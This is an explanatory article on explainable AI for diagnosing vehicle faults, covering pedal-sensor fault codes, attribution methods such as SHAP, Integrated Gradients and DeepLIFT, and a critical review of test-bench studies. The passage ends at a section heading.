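# Explainable AI for fault diagnosis in vehicles: the evidence on accuracy, trust and validation

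## What is fault diagnosis in a vehicle, and why would its output need explaining?

Fault diagnosis means detecting that a machine has a fault and identifying what kind of fault it is and where it is. In a car, much of this is done by software on embedded computers called electronic control units (ECUs), which check sensors and actuators while the car runs and store a diagnostic trouble code when a check fails. More recently, researchers have trained machine-learning models, mostly neural networks, to recognise faults from recordings of a vehicle's signals. These networks can score well on test data, but they output only a label, such as "accelerator-pedal sensor", without a reason. Explainable AI refers to methods that try to supply the reason, most often by scoring how much each input signal contributed to the output.

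A fault is an abnormal condition in a component, signal or piece of software that can lead to a failure, which is the loss of a function the system should provide. For example, a pedal sensor that reads too high has a fault, which leads to a failure if the car no longer responds correctly to the pedal. Diagnosis starts with detection (whether there is a fault), then moves to identification (what type it is) and localisation (which component or signal it is in). *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Cummins, Sommers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 102 papers on many kinds of machinery, uses the term more narrowly. It treats detection as a separate yes-or-no problem and keeps "diagnosis" for finding the cause.

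### One fault, from the pedal to the repair

A car with an electronic throttle has no cable from the accelerator pedal to the engine. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) describes one such system in detail. The US road-safety regulator had asked NASA to look for electronic causes of unintended acceleration in Toyotas. The Camry it studied has two position sensors in the pedal. The voltage from each sensor rises as the driver presses the pedal, and the second stays 0.8 volts above the first. The ECU uses the first signal to control the throttle and the second to check the first.

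Suppose the driver presses the pedal lightly, so that the two sensors should read 1.5 and 2.3 volts, but the first reads 2.1, which is 0.6 volts too high. The engine ECU digitises the voltage, subtracts the value it has learned for a released pedal and treats the result as the driver's request. Because that request is too large, the throttle valve opens further than the driver wants, more air enters, and engine torque and speed climb. In many cars the ECU also broadcasts the pedal position over the CAN bus, the shared wiring on which ECUs exchange messages, so other units may act on the wrong value. All of these changes are propagated effects of a single root cause, the error in the first sensor.

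Meanwhile the ECU compares the two pedal signals. According to NASA, the gap between them has to stay between roughly 0.4 and 1.2 volts. Here it is 0.2 volts. If that lasts about half a second, the ECU stores code P2121, which means the relation between the two signals is implausible. A short to the 5-volt supply is a worse fault. It pushes the first signal above its upper limit, and the ECU stores P2123 instead, which means high voltage on the first pedal signal. Once the ECU has declared one signal failed, it switches to the other and enters limp-home mode, in which the pedal can open the throttle by only 10 to 15 degrees.

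A technician then plugs a scan tool into the diagnostic connector and reads the code. P2123 narrows the search to one circuit, although the short could be in the sensor, the connector or the wiring. P2121 shows only that the two signals disagree, because the check gives the same result whether the first sensor reads 0.6 volts too high or the second reads 0.6 volts too low. The ECU has detected the fault, but a person with a voltmeter still has to locate it before replacing the pedal assembly. Older codes were even less specific. On the 2002 Camry, P1120 alone covered seven pedal-sensor conditions that later model years split into separate codes.

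Real faults can be messier. One owner had kept her failed pedal, and NASA took it apart. A whisker of tin about 1.9 millimetres long had grown between the two signal outputs and joined them through a resistance of 248 ohms. When NASA's team introduced the same short in a moving car, the ECU stored a code, lit the warning lamp and went into limp-home mode. After a restart, though, pressing the pedal slowly gave a jumpy response that could reach full throttle. If somebody cleared the codes while the short was still there, they did not come back. A technician who cleared the memory and took the car round the block could have found nothing stored. (Releasing the pedal still closed the throttle, and the brakes worked.)

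NASA described pairs of faults in this pedal that could in theory imitate a valid command, but found no sign that they had caused the reported unintended acceleration in Toyotas. The U.S. Department of Transportation likewise announced that there was no evidence that an electronic malfunction had caused large unintended accelerations. NASA added that a lack of proof does not make such a cause impossible. Later authors sometimes overstate NASA's finding. For example, Abboush, Ouarrad and Rausch (2026), in *Fault Detection and Explainable Classification in Automotive HIL Validation via Denoising Autoencoders*, write that a NASA report linked unintended acceleration in Toyotas to faults in the pedal position system.

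### Rules, physical models and learned models

The pedal check is an example of rule-based diagnosis, in which an engineer sets limits and the ECU compares signals with them. US emissions rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (*40 CFR 86.1806-05*) require checks of this kind. They cover circuit continuity, the "rationality" of inputs compared with other operating data, and whether outputs respond properly to commands. The reason for a code is the rule that triggered it. P2121 is in the memory because the gap fell outside its limits, and the technician can measure the gap herself.

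Rules miss some faults. Two faults that keep both pedal voltages inside the permitted band look exactly like a pressed pedal, and NASA concluded that no code or system check would catch them. Rules also cover only the faults that somebody thought of in advance.

Model-based diagnosis replaces fixed limits with equations for how the healthy system behaves. The software predicts what a sensor should read and subtracts the prediction from the measurement to get a residual. In a healthy car, residuals stay near zero, apart from noise. Each fault pushes some residuals away from zero but not others, and this pattern is called the fault's signature.

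The table below is an invented example for a simplified car. In it, the throttle follows the first pedal signal and the ECU has not yet entered limp-home mode. Residual A is the second pedal voltage minus its predicted value, which is the first pedal voltage plus 0.8 volts. Residual B is the measured throttle angle minus the angle predicted from the first pedal voltage. Residual C is the measured air flow minus the flow predicted from the second pedal voltage and the engine speed.

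| Fault | Residual A (pedal pair) | Residual B (throttle) | Residual C (air flow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pedal sensor reads too high | negative | near zero | positive |
| Throttle valve stuck too far open | near zero | positive | positive |
| Air-flow sensor reads too high | near zero | near zero | positive |

Air flow is above its prediction in every row, so a check on air flow alone would detect all three faults but could not distinguish them. The other two columns distinguish them. With the voltages from the pedal example, residual A is 2.3 − (2.1 + 0.8) = −0.6 volts, while residual B stays near zero because the throttle follows the faulty signal correctly. An engineer who doubts the diagnosis can check it one equation at a time and see why air flow differed from its prediction without being the cause.

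The model-based approach is limited by its equations. Maged, Haridy and Shen (2024) judge that it suits small systems with few inputs, and that its performance drops sharply under disturbances the model leaves out. Their review, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, covers manufacturing rather than vehicles. In the example, an air-flow equation tuned at sea level would produce a residual on a mountain pass even if nothing were broken.

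In data-driven diagnosis, engineers label recordings with the fault present in each, and a training algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels, with no need for limits or equations. Abboush, Ghannoum and Rausch (2026), in *An explainable hybrid deep learning-enabled intelligent fault detection and diagnosis approach*, built a network of this kind for vehicle test recordings. It takes in 24 signals over 500 time steps, or 12,000 numbers, and outputs seven scores, one per class. The version that names the fault type has at least 199,335 adjustable parameters (the published count leaves out the network's recurrent layers).

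People call such a network a black box. Its owner can print out every parameter, but none corresponds to a statement like "the second pedal voltage should be 0.8 volts above the first". Given the faulty pedal, the network might score "pedal sensor" highly because it learned that relation in training. The high score might instead come from an unusually open throttle, or from some quirk of the recordings that happened to accompany pedal faults. All three could give the same accuracy on test data from the same source, but only the voltage relation is likely to hold in a different car.

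Some learned models are readable. A shallow decision tree amounts to a short list of rules that an algorithm wrote, and Cummins and colleagues found that papers on fault diagnosis tended to use models that are interpretable by design. The case for accepting opaque models is that a modern vehicle's network traffic is too large, and can go wrong in too many ways, for people to write a rule for every fault. Abboush, Ouarrad and Rausch cite figures showing that a modern vehicle can have more than 120 ECUs exchanging over two million messages a minute.

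### Test benches and deliberate faults

A learned model needs many examples of faults, and cars on the road supply few with a known cause. Much of the vehicle research therefore uses a hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) bench, a rig in which real control hardware is connected to a real-time simulation of the traffic and the rest of the vehicle, including the engine and tyres. The controller receives sensor signals and sends commands as it would on the road.

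Carmakers use these benches shortly before production, when HIL testing complements or replaces some test drives on public roads. The industry usually pictures development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and matching tests coming up the right, from small pieces of software to the whole vehicle. HIL testing is near the top of the right side.

Fault injection means corrupting a signal or component on purpose, so that the true fault is known. *A Virtual Testing Framework for Real-Time Validation of Automotive Software Systems* explains that the tester chooses the fault's type, location and time, and notes that ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, highly recommends the technique. Fault injection was in use before it was applied to training neural networks. For the Toyota investigation, NASA planned a test that stepped the first pedal signal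 from 0 to 5 volts while holding the second at its idle value, to map which errors set a fault code and which fell into dead zones.

A group at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany has automated the procedure. *Hardware-in-the-Loop-Based Real-Time Fault Injection Framework for Dynamic Behavior Analysis* (Abboush, Bamal and colleagues, 2022) presented a framework for injecting faults while the simulation runs, and a later study, *Intelligent Fault Detection and Classification Based on Hybrid Deep Learning Methods*, used it to inject eight types of sensor and communication fault. In the group's 2026 work with Ghannoum, a person drives the simulated car with a real steering wheel and pedals while the software corrupts signals on the CAN bus. The pedal sensor is one of the fault locations, and the fault types include an offset (a constant added to the signal), a gain (the signal multiplied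 by a factor) and noise. The pedal example above is an offset of 0.6 volts. The tin whisker doesn't fit neatly into any of these types, because its effects changed with each restart and with how fast the driver pressed the pedal.

### Who reads an explanation

This research most directly concerns test engineers, who have to decide whether an odd recording shows a real defect and which team should fix it. In the study by Abboush and colleagues on autoencoders and language models, a single run lasts about 77 seconds and, for the gasoline car, contains about 7,700 samples of each of 15 signals, or more than 115,000 values. In one of their city-driving examples, a pedal fault showed up more strongly in the throttle signal than in the pedal signal, so an engineer who went by the largest deviation would send the report to the wrong team.

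A workshop technician decides which part to test and which to replace, usually working from one car and a few stored fault codes while a customer waits. She needs an explanation to include a measurement she can take next that could prove the diagnosis wrong.

A chart of signal scores does little to help drivers decide whether to keep driving, or fleet operators decide whether to take a vehicle out of service. NASA noted complaints suggesting that some drivers did not understand how they could protect themselves. They seemed unaware, for instance, that shifting to neutral would not harm the car or that pumping the brakes could weaken them. A plain instruction would have helped those drivers more than an explanation of the fault.

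The safety assessor judges whether the evidence for a whole design is good enough to release it. The *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System* (2018), for example, examined the hazards of errant throttle signals in fuel-cell hybrids. One convincing explanation of one fault proves very little to the assessor, who needs to know how the system behaves across all the faults and conditions it may meet.

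### Three claims and the meaning of trust

Papers in this field make three different claims for explanations, often in the same paragraph.

One argument for explaining a diagnostic model's output is that explanations help improve the model. Abboush and colleagues use attribution scores to find which signals matter in the 24-signal network, so that they can drop the rest and train a smaller network. Maged and colleagues describe explanations as a debugging tool. Researchers can test this claim without human participants by comparing the model's accuracy and the computation it needs before and after the change, on data the model has not seen.

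According to both papers, explanations help people find the root cause of a fault. This claim is harder to test, because testing it means giving engineers or technicians faults with known causes and comparing how many they diagnose correctly with and without explanations.

Another reason to explain a diagnosis is to increase users' trust. Cummins and colleagues write that explanation methods can "amplify trust", and Maged and colleagues expect users to trust a model more when they understand how it works. But more trust is good only when the model is right, so it is worth testing whether explanations lead users to trust a model as much as it deserves.

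Trust here means a person's attitude towards the system, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the system's advice, measured by whether they follow it. The two can differ, as when a technician dislikes a tool but follows its advice because she is running late. Overreliance is accepting advice that is wrong. Trust calibration is the match between how far people trust a system and how often it is right. The literature does not always distinguish these concepts. Cummins and colleagues repeat an earlier definition, under which trust is achieved once a model can effectively explain its decisions to a person. That definition makes a model trusted whenever it explains itself well, so no experiment could show otherwise.

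Suppose a diagnostic tool is right about 80 cars out of 100. A technician who always follows it replaces the wrong part 20 times. Another technician knows the tool is right 80% of the time, so she follows it on 80 cars picked at random. Her trust matches the tool's accuracy, but she does worse, because on average she accepts 16 wrong diagnoses and rejects 16 correct ones. Knowing the tool's overall accuracy does not help her judge whether a particular diagnosis is right. An explanation could help if the explanations for wrong diagnoses look different enough from the others for her to notice.

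## How do explanation methods work on vehicle signals?

An attribution is the score an explanation method gives to one input of a model. To compute it, the method has to estimate what the model would have output without that input. Different ways of estimating this can produce different scores for the same diagnosis.

### From a recording to a table of scores

A recording of a test drive is a table with one row per signal and one column per time step. Neural networks usually need an input of fixed size, so engineers cut the recording into windows. Before this step, Abboush and colleagues rescale their 24 signals so that a pressure in pascals doesn't outweigh a throttle position in per cent. For the network that locates faults, their best setting was a 500-sample window that moves forward 10 samples at a time, so neighbouring windows share 490 samples. The network gives each window seven scores: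 one for a healthy car, one each for faults in the accelerator-pedal, steering-angle and engine-speed sensors, and one for each pair of those faults.

An attribution for one window and one score is a table of the same shape as the window. A positive number means the value at that point raised the score, and a negative number means it lowered it. People usually draw the table as a heat map or add up each row to get one number per signal. However, adding up a row can hide a signal's influence. If throttle position contributes +0.4 in the first half of the window and −0.4 in the second, its total is zero even though the model depended on it.

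An attribution method can only score signals that the model receives as input. The 24 input signals in this study include throttle position, engine power and intake pressure, but not the three signals into which faults were injected (pedal position, steering angle and engine speed). The network has to recognise a pedal fault from its effects on other signals, so even a perfect attribution would point to those signals and not to the faulty sensor.

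### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applies it to models in a framework called SHAP, where the players are the model's inputs and the payoff is its output.

Take an invented model with only two inputs, throttle and engine speed. With uninformative values in place of both signals, its fault score is 0.10. With the real throttle signal only, the score is 0.40. With the real engine speed only, it is 0.30, and with both it is 0.90. The Shapley value of signal $i$ is

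$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all signals, $S$ is any subset that leaves out $i$, and $f(S)$ is the score when only the signals in $S$ have their real values. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the signals in $S$ come before $i$.

Two signals have only two orderings. Throttle raises the score from 0.10 to 0.40 when it comes first, a gain of 0.30, and from 0.30 to 0.90 when it comes second, a gain of 0.60. Its contribution is the average, 0.45. Engine speed adds 0.20 when it comes first and 0.50 when it comes second, so its contribution is 0.35. The two contributions sum to 0.80, which is the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.90.

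The signals produce 0.30 of that rise only when both are present. The Shapley value splits this joint effect equally, adding 0.15 to each signal, so someone who sees only the totals of 0.45 and 0.35 cannot tell that there is a joint effect.

Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy three conditions. The contributions must account for the whole output, a missing input must get zero, and an input's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the input matters at least as much as before. These conditions determine how to divide the output among the signals, but not what it means to leave a signal out. A network built for 24 signals cannot run on 23, so the missing signal has to be replaced with some value.

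Exact Shapley values also require a lot of computation. If each of the 24 signals is treated as one player, there are about 16.8 million subsets. If each of the 12,000 numbers in a window is treated as a player, the number of subsets has more than 3,600 digits.

### LIME and the gradient methods

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour near one input. Applied to a window, the software makes altered copies with some signals blanked out, runs the network on each copy and fits a linear model $g$ to the scores by minimising

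$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

The network's score for a copy is $f(z)$, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which signals the copy kept. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complicated explanations.

The two-signal example has only four possible copies. Suppose the unaltered window gets a weight of 1, each copy with one signal blanked gets 0.5, and the copy with both blanked gets 0.25. Without the penalty, the best fit gives throttle 0.50 and engine speed 0.40, which add up to 0.90, although the score rose by only 0.80. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's weights are a heuristic choice. They derive weights for which the same kind of fit returns Shapley values, a version called Kernel SHAP. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves warn that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model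 is strongly non-linear even close to the input.

LIME can explain any model, but it has to run the model many times. For neural networks, gradients offer an explanation with less computation. A gradient is the rate at which the model's output score changes when one input changes slightly. Used alone, it fails to show an input's importance once the score has levelled off. Suppose a fault score climbs from 0 to 1 as a rescaled signal goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. If the signal is at 2, the gradient is zero, so the explanation gives no importance to the signal that caused the alarm.

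Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use that example to motivate Integrated Gradients. Their method averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input $x'$ to the actual input $x$, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

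In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives a contribution of 1, the correct value. The contributions always add up to the difference between the scores for the actual input and the reference. Software approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral.

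Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can still disagree. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two readings, 1 and 3, and the reference is zero for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the reading of 1, because that reading set the output. The Shapley value gives each reading half, because the output would be zero if either reading were zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer, and an engineer comparing two redundant sensors could reasonably want either.

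DeepLIFT avoids the integral. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, run the network on the actual input and on the reference, and record how much each neuron's output differs between the two. They then pass credit backwards from the final score. If $C_{\Delta x\Delta t}$ is the part of the change in neuron $t$ that comes from the change in $x$, the multiplier between them is

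$$m_{\Delta x\Delta t}=\frac{C_{\Delta x\Delta t}}{\Delta x}$$

Multipliers combine from layer to layer by a chain rule, as ordinary derivatives do. When a neuron transforms a single input, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to the change in output divided by the change in input. In the levelled-off example, the multiplier is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a contribution of 1.

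DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, so it is usually much faster than Integrated Gradients. But its result can depend on how the network is built. Sundararajan and colleagues construct two networks that give the same output for every input but receive different DeepLIFT attributions.

Gradient SHAP and DeepLIFT SHAP replace the single reference with many. Gradient SHAP builds on expected gradients, which Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, define as

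$$\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

The software draws a reference from the data set $D$ and picks a random point on the line between it and the actual input. It multiplies the gradient at that point by the distance from the reference to the input, and averages over many draws. According to Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, the documentation of a software library for these methods, Gradient SHAP also adds random noise to the input. DeepLIFT SHAP runs DeepLIFT against each of several references and averages the results. The formulas that Abboush and colleagues print for Gradient SHAP and DeepLIFT SHAP instead multiply a change in the score by a gradient or by a DeepLIFT contribution. These products do not generally add up to the change being explained.

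### The reference input changes the answer

In the pedal example from the previous section, the two sensors should have read 1.5 and 2.3 volts, but the first read 2.1. Suppose a simple model calculates its fault score as the first voltage plus 0.8 minus the second. A healthy pair scores zero, and this pair scores 0.6. For a linear model with a single reference, Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT agree, and each input's contribution is its coefficient times its distance from the reference. The average voltages in the table are invented.

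| Reference input | Reference voltages | Score at the reference | Contribution of first sensor | Contribution of second sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 and 0 | 0.8 | +2.1 | −2.3 |
| Average over the drive | 1.2 and 2.0 | 0 | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| Healthy run, same pedal position | 1.5 and 2.3 | 0 | +0.6 | 0 |

With the all-zero reference, the healthy sensor gets the larger attribution, because zero volts on both sensors is itself a fault and scores higher than the fault under investigation. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that scores near zero and contains no signal, so zero volts is unsuitable here.

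Comparison with the healthy run gives the right answer only because the pedal position was known. The same voltages could have occurred if the second sensor had read 0.6 volts too low. The matching healthy run would then have been 2.1 and 2.9 volts, and the attribution would have assigned the whole 0.6 to the second sensor. A test bench with an automatic driver can repeat the drive without the fault to record a healthy run. A technician with one broken car has no such recording and cannot get the pedal position from the attribution.

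An all-zero reference can also hide a dead sensor. Both Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT multiply by the distance from the reference, so a signal stuck at zero gets a contribution of zero. Erion and colleagues describe the same effect in images, where black pixels never count as important if the reference is black. Rescaling can also mislead, because if engineers have shifted every signal to average zero, an all-zero input represents an average drive rather than a set of dead sensors.

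*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) separates Integrated Gradients into the input's distance from the reference and the accumulated gradient, which helps show why inputs far from the reference weigh more. *IG2* (2024) notes that there is no agreed best reference. Abboush and colleagues tried zero, mean, median and random references on their vehicle data and found that the choice changed which signals appeared important. The zero reference tended to exaggerate importance. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest starting from the question "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For locating a fault, the natural answer is the same car doing the same thing without the fault.

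### Signals that move together

Lundberg and Lee define leaving a signal out as averaging the model's output over the values that signal could have, given the remaining signals. This average is hard to compute, so practical versions usually draw the missing values independently of the remaining signals. In a car, that produces impossible states, such as a wide-open throttle from one recording combined with the engine speed and air flow of an idling engine. A fault-diagnosis network may well give such a combination a high fault score, because contradictory signals are typical of the faults in its training data. The method then attributes part of the diagnosis to faults that it created.

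Near-duplicate signals cause a different problem. The 24 signals in the bench study include average fuel injection twice, in milligrams per cycle and in cubic millimetres. If a network uses only the milligram signal, drawing missing values independently gives that signal all the credit, which correctly describes the network's calculation. Averaging over values that fit the remaining signals describes the information in the data, so it splits the credit between the two, because each signal can be inferred from the other. If the network uses both, they share the credit and each ranks lower than a single fuel signal would.

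Neighbouring time steps are nearly identical, so replacing one of 500 throttle samples barely changes the score. One remedy is occlusion, which replaces a whole stretch of samples at once. According to Captum, occlusion is most useful where neighbouring inputs are likely to be highly correlated. The explanation is coarser, however, because every sample in the stretch is treated the same way.

### A faster approximation for fault diagnosis

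*SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)*, by Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), combines this kind of grouping with a shortcut for the Shapley formula. The paper deals with machine vibration, where one sample often has several thousand points. Scores for points in time mostly mark the moments of impact, so the method first converts the signal to another form, such as its frequencies, and then groups neighbouring values into patches.

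SHEP considers only two cases for each patch. It removes the patch from the actual sample and measures the fall in the score, then adds the patch to background samples and measures the rise. The attribution is the average of the fall and the rise. The number of cases therefore grows in proportion to the number of patches instead of doubling with each added patch.

With two signals, these are the only cases in the Shapley formula, so SHEP gives the exact answer. For throttle, the fall is 0.60 and the rise is 0.30, which again average 0.45. With more signals, SHEP can fail completely. For example, a model might output 1 when at least two of three signals are abnormal, and 0 otherwise. If all three are abnormal, neither removing one nor adding one to a healthy background changes the output, so SHEP gives every signal zero, while the Shapley value gives each a third. A vehicle fault that disturbs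 many signals at once could cause a similar failure.

On simulated vibration data converted to frequencies, SHEP took 11.6 seconds per sample with the finest patches, compared with 61.3 seconds for a sampling version of SHAP. With the coarsest patches, the times fell to 0.38 and 18.2 seconds, but these patches blurred together evidence for one fault and the absence of evidence for another. On bearing and gearbox data, the similarity between SHEP and SHAP mostly exceeded 0.8, where 1 means the same pattern. Neither data set came from a vehicle, and close agreement with SHAP shows only that SHEP is a good substitute for it, not that either method is right about the fault.

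### One diagnosis or a whole data set

An attribution for one window is a local explanation. Averaging attributions over thousands of windows gives a global ranking of signals. Abboush and colleagues compute both, and also average the attributions for each fault class.

Another global method, permutation importance, shuffles one signal's values across the test data and measures how much the model's error increases. It needs many labelled examples, so it cannot explain a single diagnosis.

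Global and local rankings of signals can differ without either being wrong. Maged and colleagues simulated a data set with 1,000 samples and 10 inputs, and found that a random forest's overall ranking differed notably from LIME's ranking for one sample. A signal that is decisive for diagnosing one rare fault can rank near the bottom globally. An engineer who wants to drop signals to make the network smaller needs the global ranking, but should also check it class by class. Knowing that engine power matters on average is of little use to a technician diagnosing one car.

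### Reconstruction errors, heat maps and counterfactuals

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Engineers train it only on recordings from healthy machines, so it tends to rebuild unfamiliar patterns badly. *An Explainable Deep Learning-Based Predictive Maintenance Solution for Air Compressor Condition Monitoring* (Ciobotaru, Corches and colleagues, 2025) mentions a system of this kind that computes anomaly scores for factory compressors. The explanation takes little extra computation. The software averages the squared difference between the measured and rebuilt values for each signal, and treats the signal with the largest error as suspect.

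All the signals pass through the same compressed representation, so a wrong pedal voltage can spoil the rebuilt throttle signal as well as the rebuilt pedal signal. Even if the rebuilding were perfect, a large error would only show where the recording looks unusual, which may be an effect of the fault rather than its source. Researchers have tried to go further with methods such as ARCANA, which Abboush and colleagues describe as a way to analyse the causes of anomalies that an autoencoder detects in wind turbines.

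Some networks contain attention weights, which set how strongly different parts of the input feed into later layers. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that plotting these weights only partly explains a recurrent network's output, because information also reaches the output through the memory cell and the recurrent state.

Grad-CAM makes a heat map from a late convolutional layer, usually the last. It averages the gradient of the score within each of the layer's channels, multiplies each channel's activations by its average, adds the channels together and discards negative values. This suits images, where a position in the layer corresponds to a position in the picture. In the 24-signal network, the first layer mixes all the signals into 32 channels, so a Grad-CAM map of the last convolutional layer would show which moments mattered but not which signals.

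A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the diagnosis. In the pedal example, the gap between the two voltages is 0.2 volts and the lower limit is 0.4. Lowering the first voltage by 0.2 volts would clear the code, and so would raising the second by the same amount. Because the two changes are equally small, they don't show where the fault is, and neither restores the correct reading, which is 0.6 volts away. But they give the technician two voltages to measure. For a network with many signals, a counterfactual also has to be physically possible, so a change in throttle position with no change in air flow would be of little use.

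### Readable models and the "white box" claim

The alternative is to build a model that people can read directly, such as a small decision tree. Another is the explainable boosting machine, which adds up one learned curve for each input, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of inputs. An engineer can plot every curve and see exactly how much a given pressure adds to the fault score.

S. M. Farea and colleagues built one such machine for air-pressure systems in heavy vehicles. Ciobotaru and colleagues report that it reached 91.4% accuracy on data from 110 healthy and 30 faulty vehicles. Labelling every vehicle healthy would have scored about 79%, so the model had learned something, but less than an accuracy of 91.4% suggests.

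People can understand a readable model only if they can understand its inputs. A curve for air flow at the 237th sample of a window means very little. Engineers therefore have to summarise each window first, for example by the average gap between two voltages, and the model cannot detect a fault that doesn't change the summaries. Maged and colleagues note that readable models may be less accurate than complex ones, and that explanations added after training are more common in fault detection.

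Abboush and colleagues wrongly describe their network as a "white-box" model once they have added attributions. Computing attributions does not change the network's parameters or make them easier to interpret. The group used the rankings to cut the inputs from 24 signals to 10, but the model was still a convolutional and recurrent network. Sundararajan and colleagues state that their own attribution method does not address interactions between inputs or the logic a network uses.

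In the two-signal example, the Shapley values don't show how the model combines the signals. The original model scores 0.10 when neither signal is abnormal, 0.40 when only throttle is, 0.30 when only engine speed is and 0.90 when both are. Suppose a second model starts at 0.10 and adds 0.45 for abnormal throttle and 0.35 for abnormal engine speed. When both signals are abnormal, it also scores 0.90, and its Shapley values are 0.45 and 0.35, the same as the original's. But when only throttle is abnormal, the original model scores 0.40 and the additive one scores 0.55, so with an alarm threshold of 0.50 only the additive model reports a fault.

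## What happened when explanations were tried on a vehicle test bench?

In 2026 the Clausthal group published two studies that attach explanations to diagnoses of faults on its test bench. In the March study, the group trained the 24-signal network described above, explained it with attribution scores, and then used the same scores to shrink it. In the July study, *Fault Detection and Explainable Classification in Automotive HIL Validation* (Abboush, Ouarrad and Rausch, 2026), the group gave a language model a numerical summary of a recording and had it name the fault and write a short reason. The group reports high accuracy in both studies but did not test the explanations on engineers in either.

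### The bench and its faults

*Representative Dataset Generation Framework for AI-based Failure Analysis during real-time Validation* (Abboush, Knieke and Rausch, 2026) describes how the bench produces a fault. The control software runs on a prototyping unit that stands in for a production ECU. The fault-injection software changes signals passing between that unit and the simulator, so nobody has to alter the engine model or the control software.

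The effects of a fault can look unlike the fault itself. In one run, Abboush and colleagues froze the engine-speed signal 10 seconds into the drive, and the engine went from about 750 to 2,300 revolutions per minute. In another, they dropped messages from the pedal sensor. This had no obvious effect on engine speed or vehicle speed until 75 seconds into the drive, when the car began to jerk severely. When they froze the pedal signal and delayed the engine-speed signal at the same time, the car failed to accelerate and slowed to 18 km/h.

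### A network that locates faults

For the March study, a person drove the simulated car on a highway, through lane changes and in a city. The group built two data sets of about 1.7 million time steps each. One varies the type of fault (noise, gain, offset and the three possible pairs), and the other varies the fault's location (pedal sensor, steering-angle sensor, engine-speed sensor and the three pairs). Each data set also includes the fault-free car, which makes seven classes, so random guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

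The network first passes a window through convolutional layers, which pick out short patterns such as a sudden step. Recurrent layers then carry information along the window. One version located the fault correctly in 97.40% of test windows, and the other named the type correctly in 97.19%. (The study's conclusion attaches these two figures to the wrong tasks. The tables of layers look swapped as well, so the count of 199,335 parameters given for the fault-type network may belong to the location network.)

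Three simpler recurrent networks located 43.07%, 57.73% and 74.45% of the faults. Some of the large gap between these networks and the group's own design may come from tuning, because the group describes a search over window lengths, layer counts and layer sizes only for its own design. The location network did worst on faults in the steering sensor alone, with 88% correct, and made no errors on the pair of pedal and engine-speed faults.

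These are percentages of windows, not drives. The group also balanced the classes and cut the recordings into overlapping windows before splitting the data into training and test sets, which can inflate accuracy.

### Sixteen sets of scores

The group ran four attribution methods on the location network: Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP and DeepLIFT SHAP. It ran each method with four reference inputs (zero, mean, median and random), which gave 16 sets of scores.

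The explanations varied with both the reference and the method. With the zero reference, engine power and the temperature at the compressor outlet stood out. With random references, the car's target acceleration and the air-fuel ratio at the catalytic converter ranked higher. Air flow at the throttle stood out with the mean reference under DeepLIFT SHAP, and the amount of fuel injected stood out with the median. Integrated Gradients gave moderate, stable scores, while Gradient SHAP gave widely spread scores and tended to exaggerate the extremes.

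The group prefers DeepLIFT SHAP because its rankings are smoother and change less from one reference to another. This makes them easier to read, but averaging over many references would smooth almost any set of scores, whether or not they were correct. The group would have needed a case where it already knew which signals the network depended on to find out which method is right.

The methods also differ in run time. The table lists run times in seconds for the original location network and for a version the group later retrained on ten signals.

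| Method | 24 signals | 10 signals |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient SHAP | 3.53 | 3.65 |
| DeepLIFT | 3.65 | 3.55 |
| Integrated Gradients | 19.56 | 19.29 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 32.83 | 32.19 |

The group's preferred method is therefore about nine times slower than the two fastest. The group does not state how many windows each run covered, so the times can be used to compare methods but not to work out how long an engineer would wait for one explanation.

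The study also included a heat map of "interactions" between signals. It defines two signals as interacting when their joint contribution exceeds the sum of their separate ones. But it describes the map's entries as correlations, and turbocharger speed has a value of exactly 1.0 with itself, so the map seems to show which signals tend to receive credit together. Turbocharger speed and turbine flow score 0.90, for example, but they rise and fall together in any working engine, regardless of how the network uses them.

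### Cutting the inputs from 24 to 10

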